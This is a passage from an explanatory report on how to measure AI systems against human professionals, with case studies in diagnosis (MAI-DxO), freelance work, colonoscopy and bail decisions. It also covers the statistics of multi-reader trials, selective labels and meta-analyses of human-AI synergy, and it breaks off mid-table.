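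Changing the comparison population can reverse a result even if the AI stays the same. Suppose, as a simplification, that half of all adults have finished upper secondary school and that they all outscore everyone who hasn't. An AI that outperforms 60% of all adults then outperforms everyone in the lower half but only a fifth of the upper half. It scores above the median for all adults but far below the median for Burnell and colleagues' sample.

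Both scales are useful for tracking how capable AI is becoming in general, but they're of little use to the clinic's board, because no hospital would let a randomly chosen adult read mammograms, even an educated one. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and write that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the work it will do.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the doctors it beat

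Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows how much the conditions of a comparison matter. The system runs a language model as a simulated panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the panel decides what to ask about the patient's history, what matters in the physical examination, and then which tests to order, revising its working diagnosis as results arrive. Most earlier medical AI received all the information at once, so it did not have to do a large part of a doctor's work.

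Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) compared the company's system with 21 practising physicians from the US and UK, each with 5 to 20 years of experience, who averaged 20%. They worked without colleagues, textbooks or generative AI. Microsoft set these limits to compare the system with raw human performance, but in practice few doctors would handle a baffling case without looking anything up.

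The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026, adds a fairer condition in which physicians could use textbooks and online references. It used 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases, while physicians reached it in 22% without reference material and 36% with it. In the emergency cases, it reports that the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

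Letting the doctors look things up therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, or a bit less than a quarter. The rule against looking things up accounts for a substantial part of the system's lead, but not most of it.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of doctors. The physicians were generalists working alone, but hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team, so the study can't show whether MAI-DxO is better or worse than the people who would handle such a patient. The emergency cases are closer to what a generalist sees, and the gap there was still large, at 33 points. Every patient in the complex cases has something unusual, so those cases also can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with an ordinary headache.

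The benchmark also estimated the cost of the tests that each system ordered. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the models that Microsoft ran inside MAI-DxO, scored 78.9% on the complex cases with only a short prompt, at about $8,400 a case. The MAI-DxO orchestrator raised the score by about four percentage points and cut the cost by roughly $3,000. A version tuned to save money scored 81% at less than half the cost of comparison systems. These costs are simulated, and no hospital has yet made these savings.

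So most of the advantage over doctors came from the underlying model, and the orchestrator mainly lowered costs. It helped weaker models more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%. In the emergency cases it made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or costs.

### Equal conditions or ordinary ones

Taking away the doctor's textbook arguably makes the closed-book test less equal, even if the AI cannot search the web, because a language model has already absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training. Burnell and colleagues run into a similar problem. Psychologists usually restrict the tools that people can use in a test, while AI systems often come with tools built in. Crediting the system for those tools is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

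Which test is fairer depends on what someone wants to conclude. A researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons better than people should equalise everything except reasoning, as far as possible. A hospital choosing between two ways of treating patients should compare them as they would operate in practice. A doctor without reference materials is an irrelevant baseline for the hospital, because it would never have doctors work without them.

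A comparison must also test the AI under ordinary conditions, which may hurt its performance more than the doctors'. Simulated patients answer the system's questions clearly, while real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out important symptoms. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using chatbots identified a relevant condition far less often than the same chatbots did when researchers gave them the written scenarios directly. Doctors also face interruptions and full waiting rooms, which no benchmark includes. A hospital therefore learns fairly little about how either would perform in practice from a comparison that gives the AI a tidy written case and the doctors a quiet room.

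Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that comes closer to ordinary practice, with real patients and doctors who keep their usual resources. Patients will receive standard care, including specialist consultations, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft gave no start date.

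A doctor's ordinary tools may now include a chatbot, which will increasingly complicate these comparisons. If the evaluator allows the chatbot, the "human" baseline is human-with-AI, and if the evaluator forbids it, the conditions are no longer ordinary. An honest evaluation tests both conditions and labels them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of AI alone against people alone measure something different from tests of the two working together, and that researchers too often treat the first as the only comparison worth making. They would keep solo tests for cheap screening and reserve tests with real human partners for systems close to deployment. Deciding whether AI should ever treat patients on its own requires both kinds of evidence.

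### A professional's finished project as the standard

For freelance work, an evaluator can compare an AI system's work with work a professional has already delivered, instead of running a lab study. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses projects that freelancers completed for pay in fields such as design, architecture and video production. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges compare the two results. The agent's score is the share of projects in which the judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

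When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5% on its tasks, which were work that people had paid for. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3%, about sixteen times as high. It reported about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

One strength of the design is that the professionals worked under ordinary conditions, with their own software and as much time as the job needed. Another is that they wanted to satisfy the client, while participants in a paid experiment may care much less about the result.

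The 41.3% is harder to interpret, because the freelancer's file is the standard and so scores 100% by construction. Suppose a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did the same projects. If the judges never called a pair equal, the second would win half the time and score 50%. If they called a share t of the pairs equal, the second would score (1 + t)/2, which is 60% when t is one fifth. So an AI might match a typical professional with a score well below 100%, and how far below depends on how often the judges see two pieces of work as equally good.

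A collection of completed projects also leaves out the jobs that freelancers abandoned, delivered late or had rejected by the client. If the second freelancer delivered usable work only 80% of the time, the 60% would fall to 48%.

Skilled people can fail surprisingly often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks it set for AI agents. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the two sets of longer tasks, and in 236 of 249 (95%) on a set of short tasks.

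Those people were working on unfamiliar problems for an evaluator, and some might have succeeded in their own jobs, with colleagues to ask and more at stake. The 51% is therefore a poor estimate of how often freelancers fail, but it is a good reason to doubt any comparison that assumes the human never fails. An AI that completes 60% of such tasks looks unreliable compared with an imagined professional who completes them all, but it does better than the professionals METR paid.

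The omission doesn't always favor people, though. A client can ask a freelancer for changes, and a freelancer who is unsure about the brief can ask the client. A single comparison of finished files doesn't account for an AI being quick to revise or hard to work with.

### How a baseline goes out of date

In a comparison between people and AI, the AI results go out of date faster. By the time *Science* published the MAI-DxO results, Microsoft had also run the system with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April 2026, and the score on complex cases had risen to almost 87%. Without the orchestrator, however, GPT-5.5 scored 72%, below GPT-5's 78.9%. The published 83% is for a model that a hospital might no longer be able to buy, so the hospital would have to test the current model to know whether it scores higher or lower.

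Human baselines also go out of date. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index finished their projects before the index existed, and many freelancers now use AI for the same kind of work. They may be faster or better than the people whose work the index uses as its standard. If so, a benchmark that keeps the old work will overstate how well AI compares with the people a client could hire today.

People may also get worse at working without AI once they are used to having it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the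 doctor had the AI.

The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Inexperience does not explain it, because each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

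Loss of skill is one plausible explanation. Doctors who expect the software to point out growths may search less actively, and the habit may persist when the software is off. But the study was observational, and the two periods were not randomised. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients healthier in ways that the adjustment missed. The study also covered only one country and a few months.

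Whether the AI appeared to help with colonoscopies in the second period depends on the baseline. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is about 3 percentage points above their colleagues' unaided rate in the same months but about 3 points below the unaided rate before the AI arrived. The first comparison is right if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, in which case the AI helped. If the doctors had lost skill, the second comparison is closer to the truth, because the AI was only making up for part of a decline that it had caused.

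An ordinary trial that started after the AI arrived would have measured only the gain. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure similar hospitals that had not adopted the AI over the same months. Such hospitals become harder to find as more of them buy the software. A health service could prepare by keeping some doctors working without AI, or by having every doctor work without it on a random share of cases, and continuing to count what they find.

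## Measuring the error rate of each configuration

To find out whether doctors, software or the two together make the fewest errors, a health service has to give all three the same cases, or cases that differ only by chance. Otherwise, any difference in error rates may be due to differences between the patients. The German radiologists who found more cancers with AI chose when to use it, so the scans they used it on may have been different to begin with.

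### The same cases, three ways

The cleanest comparison uses stored cases. A researcher collects a few hundred old scans for which biopsies or years of follow-up have shown who was ill. The software scores every scan, and each radiologist reads every scan twice, once with the software's output and once without. Researchers can't repeat a bail hearing or an emergency consultation this way, so they assign each new case at random to one of the configurations. With enough cases, random assignment makes the groups similar, even in ways that nobody recorded.

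A radiologist who reads the same scan with and without AI may remember it the second time, which can bias the comparison. Researchers therefore usually leave several weeks between the readings and have half the radiologists start with the AI. In a quicker design, the radiologist sees the AI's output right after the unaided reading and can change the answer. But this also gives the radiologist a second look at the scan, which might improve accuracy even if the AI's output doesn't help.

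Telling people the right answer after each case also distorts the result. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, discusses a well-known experiment in which untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk score. The participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. In later experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse.

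A reading that says only "recall" or "don't recall" is easy to mark, but a written diagnosis or a piece of legal advice needs a grader. Graders should not know whether a person, an AI system or both produced the answer, because someone who distrusts AI may mark the same answer more harshly if they think AI wrote it. Removing the names may not be enough if graders can recognise a chatbot's style. Researchers can check by asking the graders to guess the source of each answer, and if they guess well, the blinding has failed.

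Stored cases also differ from ordinary work. In the prostate study described earlier, 53 of 127 men had significant cancer, a far higher proportion than in a screening programme. Readers in such studies also know that no patient is waiting for their answer. The comparison between configurations may still be fair, but a hospital shouldn't expect the same error rates in practice.

### Uncertainty from readers and from cases

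Radiologists call this design a *multi-reader, multi-case study*. Its results depend on which scans the researcher chose and which readers they recruited, since some people benefit from AI more than others. A hospital that wants to apply the results to its own radiologists and patients needs a margin of error that accounts for variation among both readers and scans.

Suppose R radiologists each read C diseased scans with and without AI, and the researcher averages the gain in the share they catch. Roughly,

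variance of the average gain = σ_R²/R + σ_C²/C + σ_E²/(R × C)

where σ_R is how much the gain varies between readers, σ_C is how much it varies between scans, and σ_E is the remaining variation from one reading to the next. Take five radiologists, 100 diseased scans and an average gain of 6 percentage points, with invented values of 6, 30 and 40 points for the three sigmas.

| What the analysis allows for | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
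|---|---|---|
| 500 unrelated readings | 2.3 points | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Variation between scans only | 3.5 points | −0.8 to 12.8 |
| Variation between scans and readers | 4.4 points | −2.6 to 14.6 |

The full calculation doesn't show whether the AI helps or harms, but a researcher who treated the 500 readings as unrelated would conclude that it helps. With only five readers, the standard error would be 2.7 points even with an unlimited number of scans. Twenty readers and 1,000 diseased scans would reduce it to 1.7 points.

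When the AI works alone, there is no variation between readers if the software always gives the same scan the same score. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers should run it repeatedly and treat the runs somewhat like different readers.

### When the right answer is an opinion

Some tasks have no independent test, such as a biopsy, to establish the right answers, so a panel of experts has to decide them. A perfect system can then score lower than a flawed one. Suppose three senior radiologists jointly judge 1,000 scans and are wrong about 100. A perfect system would disagree with them on those 100 and score 90%. A radiologist might be wrong about 120 scans, including 70 that the panel also got wrong. She would disagree with the panel on the 50 scans that only she got wrong and the 30 that only the panel got wrong, so she would score 92%.

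The distortion favours people when the panel and the readers trained in the same hospitals and overlook the same things. It also favours software that was trained on the labels of similar experts and reproduces their mistakes.

Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the readers they are testing off the panel, and by reporting how often the panel's members agreed before discussing a case. Once a system agrees with each expert as often as the experts agree with each other, comparing it with them can reveal little more about its accuracy. Checking a random sample of verdicts against better evidence also helps. The sample should include cases where the panel and the system agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

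In law, the only standard for judging an answer is often someone's opinion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that it is hard to measure whether a judgment is legally correct or an award of damages appropriate. A study that scores AI against lawyers' views on such questions measures agreement with lawyers, and should report the result as agreement rather than "accuracy".

Researchers can check a judge's bail prediction against what the defendant does after release. They usually count rearrests, but these depend on how closely the police watch a neighbourhood, and many crimes go unreported. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because they depend much less on policing.

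### The outcome that nobody sees

In bail research, the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can see. This is called the *selective labels* problem, and it is worse than bad records. If a judge releases someone, the court can find out whether the police arrest that person again, but if the judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done outside. The problem is milder in medicine. Radiologists don't order biopsies for the women they send home, but a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually.

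Assuming that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same record can underestimate how many would have been rearrested. Suppose 100 arrested men have the same age, criminal history and charge. A judge releases 60 of them, and the police rearrest 12, or 20%. Applying that rate to the other 40 gives an estimate of 20 rearrests in total if the judge had released everyone. But the judge may have jailed those 40 because of something missing from the database, such as a threat to a witness. If half of them would have been rearrested, the total would be 32. The assumption would then make the judge look needlessly harsh and a lenient algorithm look better than it is.

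Judges may also have aims that a prediction leaves out, such as punishment or deterrence in sentencing. Economists call these *omitted payoffs*. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender because the crime was serious hasn't necessarily made a bad prediction.

### Randomising the advice

In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published a way to compare a judge alone with a judge who has AI advice, without guessing what any jailed person would have done if released. It requires an experiment in which the judge sees the advice only in randomly chosen cases. The judge still makes every decision, so courts can run the experiment even where the law requires a human to decide.

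Suppose the trial gives these results per 1,000 cases:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 700 | −50 |
| Released and reoffended (false negatives) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Released and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 600 | 570 | −30 |
| Given cash bail, would not have reoffended (false positives) | unknown | unknown | +30 |

The first three rows come straight from court records, and the last follows from the randomisation. Everyone who would stay out of trouble if released is either a true negative (released) or a false positive (given cash bail). Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of such people. If one group has 30 fewer true negatives than the other, it must therefore have about 30 more false positives, although nobody knows the total number of false positives in either group.

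The change in classification risk, the weighted sum of the two kinds of error, is therefore

change in false negatives − w × change in true negatives = −20 + 30w

per 1,000 cases. The advice helps only if the loss weight w is below 2/3. Someone who thinks a needless cash bail order is half as bad as a release that ends in a new crime should want the judge to see the advice, and someone who thinks they are equally bad should not.

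The calculation's main attraction is that it makes no assumption about why judges decide as they do. It does assume that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision. Defendants who learned that they had been rated dangerous might behave differently whatever the judge decided. It also assumes that cases don't influence one another. A judge who sees the score in one case might use similar reasoning in the next case without a score, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

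### Bounding the AI alone

No court in the trial decided cases by the score alone, so the error rate of the score alone is harder to estimate. Researchers can still compute the recommendation based on the score in every case and compare it with the judge's decision.

Among the 1,000 cases without advice, those where the judge's decision matches the score's don't affect the comparison, because the errors are the same. Suppose using the score alone would have meant cash bail for 200 of the people the judge released, and court records show that 50 of them reoffended and 150 did not. Using the score alone would then have avoided 50 false negatives and added 150 false positives.

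Suppose the score would also have released 100 of the people to whom the judge gave cash bail. Nobody knows how many of them would have reoffended, so call the number k. Releasing them would add k false negatives and remove 100 − k false positives. The loss of the score alone minus the loss of the judge alone is

(k − 50) + w × (50 + k)

and k could be anything from 0 to 100.

| Loss weight | If none of the 100 would have reoffended | If all of them would have |
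|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −25 | +125 |
| 1 | 0 | +200 |
| 2 | +50 | +350 |

At w = 2, the judge does better whatever k is. At w = 0.5, either the judge or the score could be better, depending on k, and more data of the same kind would not show which. The distance between the two bounds is 100 × (1 + w), where 100 is the number of people the judge holds and the score would release, so the distance grows with that number. People the judge releases and the score would hold don't widen the bounds, because their outcomes are on record.

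In the real trial, such disagreements were fairly rare. The judge gave cash bail against the score's advice in 89 of 943 cases (9.4%) without seeing the score, and in 70 of 948 (7.4%) after seeing it, according to counts in a 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Because the trial assigned cases to the two groups at random, the researchers can use whichever group gives the tighter bound. At w = 1, the lower and upper bounds on the difference in error rates are then at most about 15 percentage points apart, before allowing for sampling error.

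### The Dane County trial

The advice in Dane County, Wisconsin, came from the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for release or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests.

Seeing the score made the judge decide against it about 5.6 percentage points less often, in a quarter of cases rather than roughly 30%. It did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions or of either kind of error, and the judge was no better at picking the right cases in which to decide against the score.

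The advice may still have helped. If it had reduced false negatives from 150 to 130 per 1,000, as in the invented example, a simple comparison of groups this size would have detected the change only about one time in four. A trial would need around 4,700 cases in each group to detect that reduction four times in five.

The score alone would have produced more false positives than the judge, but the difference in false negatives was mostly too uncertain to tell which did better. The judge does better once w reaches 1.78 for new crimes, as noted earlier, 1.63 for missed court dates, and 0.35 for violent crimes. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent arrest, so a policy that gives cash bail to many more people will mostly give it to people who would not have been violent. But many would weigh one violent crime more heavily than ten needless bail orders, and at that weight the data don't show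 whether the judge or the score does better.

The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide each case. It was harsher than the judge too, with substantially more false positives and no clear reduction in false negatives. They told the model to set cash bail if the risks were "too high" but didn't define a threshold, so some of its harshness may come from the threshold it used. It also didn't see the hearing. Llama 3 is also an old model, so its results are poor evidence of how current ones would do.

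The data were interim, covering around 40% of the cases the trial enrolled, and came from one county that used a simple score. The recommendation may also affect decisions separately from the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A county that showed judges the risk ratings without a recommendation would be testing a different configuration of people working with AI.

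### Correct decisions that prevent nothing

Griffin, Danser and colleagues had already published results from the whole trial in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the score changed decisions modestly. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without payment when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of the cases with the score led to a new crime, compared with 27% of those without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

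Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been bad at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low ratings for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people, who would misbehave if released without payment but not if given bail.

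If that estimate is right, a fall in the error count doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in crime. Classification risk treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have reoffended if released, even if that person pays, goes home and reoffends. In the invented trial, 20 fewer false negatives means that the judge set cash bail for 20 more people who would have reoffended if released, some of whom may have paid and reoffended. A hospital would have the same problem if it counted every cancer found as a success, even those it could not treat.

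Before these findings were available, the county decided to provide the score for every eligible defendant from January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. After that, there was no group without the score to compare with.

In another trial, some of the same researchers try to count the rearrests that bail prevents. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants into four types: those who would not be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only if not given bail, those who would be rearrested either way, and those who would be rearrested only if given bail. An evaluator can then treat bail as a better decision when it would prevent a rearrest than when it would not.

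They applied this to 9,855 cases in Utah. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, judges set cash bail when the score would have recommended release. With the score, the share was 46.1%. The same assessment was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin but far more lenient than the judges in Utah, so its harshness depends on the local recommendation formula and the local judges.

With so much disagreement, the bounds used in Dane County could be up to about 92 percentage points apart at w = 1, too wide to be useful. Imai and colleagues therefore make the stronger assumption that once they adjust for everything in the case file, nothing else connects a judge's decision with what the defendant later did. Utah judges decide from these paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the police officer's account of the arrest. The assumption gives a single estimate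 for each configuration instead of a range, but only if their statistical model captures whatever the judges noticed in the officer's account.

The worse we assume cash bail to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges with the score did better than judges without it. This makes sense because the score made these judges more lenient.

### Studies in which algorithms beat judges

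The best-known evidence for algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The study was not a randomized trial, but courts had assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 20 reoffend, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 17 reoffend. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 releases and have the algorithm jail the ten it rates most dangerous. If six of those ten reoffended, 14 reoffenders remain among the 80 people still released, compared with the strict judge's 17. The researchers know all these outcomes because the algorithm only jails people whom the lenient judge released.

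This works only up to the release rate of the most lenient judges. Even those judges jail some people, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about what these people would have done if released. The researchers reduced the problem of omitted payoffs by studying a place where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, the algorithm could cut crime in simulations by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges did better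 than they did, which suggests that much of the variation in their decisions was noise.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the sample contained 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people.

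Angelova and colleagues also relied on differences between judges who received comparable cases. These studies and the trials ask different questions and deal with the missing outcomes in different ways:

| Study | Main comparison | What chance decided | How it handles unseen outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Judge with and without a simple score; score alone | Whether the judge saw the score | Cancels them out, or bounds them |
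| Imai and colleagues | Judge with and without the same score | Whether the judge saw the score | Assumes that the files explain the judges' choices |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Judges alone against a machine-learning model | Which judge got the case | Uses lenient judges' releases, then tries assumptions |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges' overrides against the algorithm | Which judge got the case | Uses differences between judges |

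The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a flexible model on local cases, while Dane County used a points formula designed for use across the country. Kleinberg and colleagues also compared their model with judges at the same release rate, so the model could outperform the judges only through better choices about whom to jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Dane County score's recommendations without adjusting them. A score that ranked people well but recommended bail too readily could pass the test of Kleinberg and colleagues and still do worse than the Dane County judge. The remedy would be to change that score's threshold rather than discard the score.

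An algorithm that performs best in a simulation may change little in a courtroom, where judges are free to ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used, but assumed less about what the judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges made such mistakes led to better results than leaving every case to the judges. When the algorithm decided every case, whether it did better than the judges depended on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

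## When a person working with AI does better or worse than AI alone

In Rambachan's reanalysis, the algorithm took over only some of the judges' cases. In most workplaces, a person instead sees the AI's answer in every case and then decides. This can produce augmentation without synergy, meaning that the person does better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

### The override condition

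Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share c of the AI's errors and overturns a share v of its right answers. The final answer is then right in a share

a(1 − v) + (1 − a)c

of cases, which is higher than a only if

(1 − a)c > av

A person reviewing an AI's answers does better than the AI alone only if they correct more errors than they add. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects 30% of its errors, the reviewer must overturn fewer than about 3.3% of its right answers, or one in 30, to improve on it. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.3%, or one in 330, because the AI gives 99 right answers for every wrong one and the reviewer has many more chances to add an error than to correct one.

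Solving the condition for a gives a < c/(c + v). For example, a reviewer who corrects 30% of an AI's errors and overturns 5% of its right answers improves the results if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time, and worsens them if it is right more often than that.

Suppose this reviewer scores 80% alone, the AI scores 90% alone, and together they score 88.5%. The joint score is 8.5 points higher than the reviewer's but 1.5 points lower than the AI's. A trial that didn't test the AI alone would show only the gain.

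The condition treats all errors as equally bad, so a clinic also has to apply its loss weight. The invented clinic's radiologists using the AI easily meet the condition on accuracy, but they are a better choice than the AI alone only if the loss weight is above 1/150.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues made the first large synthesis of this evidence in 2024. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g.

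Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. If people average 80% with AI and 74% without it, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference is 0.6 standard deviations. With 40 participants in total, the correction reduces this to 0.59.

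The average g for augmentation was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), so AI generally helped people by a fair amount. The average g for synergy, which compares the combination with whichever of the person and the AI did better alone, was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about what the researchers measured would therefore have done better, on average, using the better of the two alone.

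People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (effect size g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two of the tasks they discuss make the reversal easier to see because both used the same design, the same pool of participants and AI with the same accuracy, 73%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, which is worse than the AI alone. When it was to classify images of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI, which is better than the AI alone.

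The override condition helps explain these results. In the bird task, the AI was wrong on 27% of the images, and people working with it scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In the hotel task, people working with the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone. If they corrected 30% of its errors, they must also have overturned about one in six of its right answers.

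Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Someone who knows birds can correct more of the AI's errors because they know more of the right answers, even if they have no special skill in judging the AI.

Synergy also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in about 85% of the results, the synergy g was −0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero but was significantly higher than for choices. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although many researchers had studied both.

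### The 2026 update

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the synthesis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier synthesis. Augmentation averaged 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

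The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments. The rest, more than nine in ten, have no AI-alone result, so they can't show whether the person improved on the AI. The 54 experiments may also be unusual, because a researcher who expects the AI to do well alone has more reason to test it alone.

People and AI did better on both augmentation and synergy when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The new finding is more encouraging, but it is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Explanations were also associated with more augmentation in the new analysis,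 unlike in 2024.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after a full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks covered equally small samples. Errors on that scale would hardly turn a clear loss into a gain, but they could affect the findings about smaller groups of studies.

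### What an average of experiments can't show

A g of −0.35 is hard to convert into misses and false alarms because g depends on how much participants' scores vary. A six-point gain has a g of 1.2 if the standard deviation is five points, but 0.3 if it is 20 points. The average also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which a hospital would value very differently.

The results vary so much that the average predicts little about any one use. According to a standard statistic, about 94% of the variation in the update's synergy results reflects real differences between experiments or measures rather than chance. A positive result on one task and a negative result on another can therefore both be right.

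Comparing the pair with the better partner also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 80%. A small experiment might measure them at 77% and 83%, and the pair would then have to beat 83% instead of 80%. This bias is largest when the partners are about equally accurate, so it is unlikely to explain the large losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 where the AI was stronger.

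Selective publication may also have inflated the augmentation estimate. In the update, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. For synergy, selective publication would probably make the loss look smaller, since journals are more likely to publish papers in which people and AI together outperform either alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the synergy loss to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

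### Doctors who turned down good advice

An average can't show whether people follow the AI too much or too little. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides counts that can show this, from seven sets of clinical results. In each set, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, then made a final decision. The counts record whether the first diagnosis, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right, so c and v can be calculated. Here v includes cases where a doctor kept a wrong first diagnosis although the AI was right.

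| Task | Doctors first | AI alone | Doctors with AI | c | v | v must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
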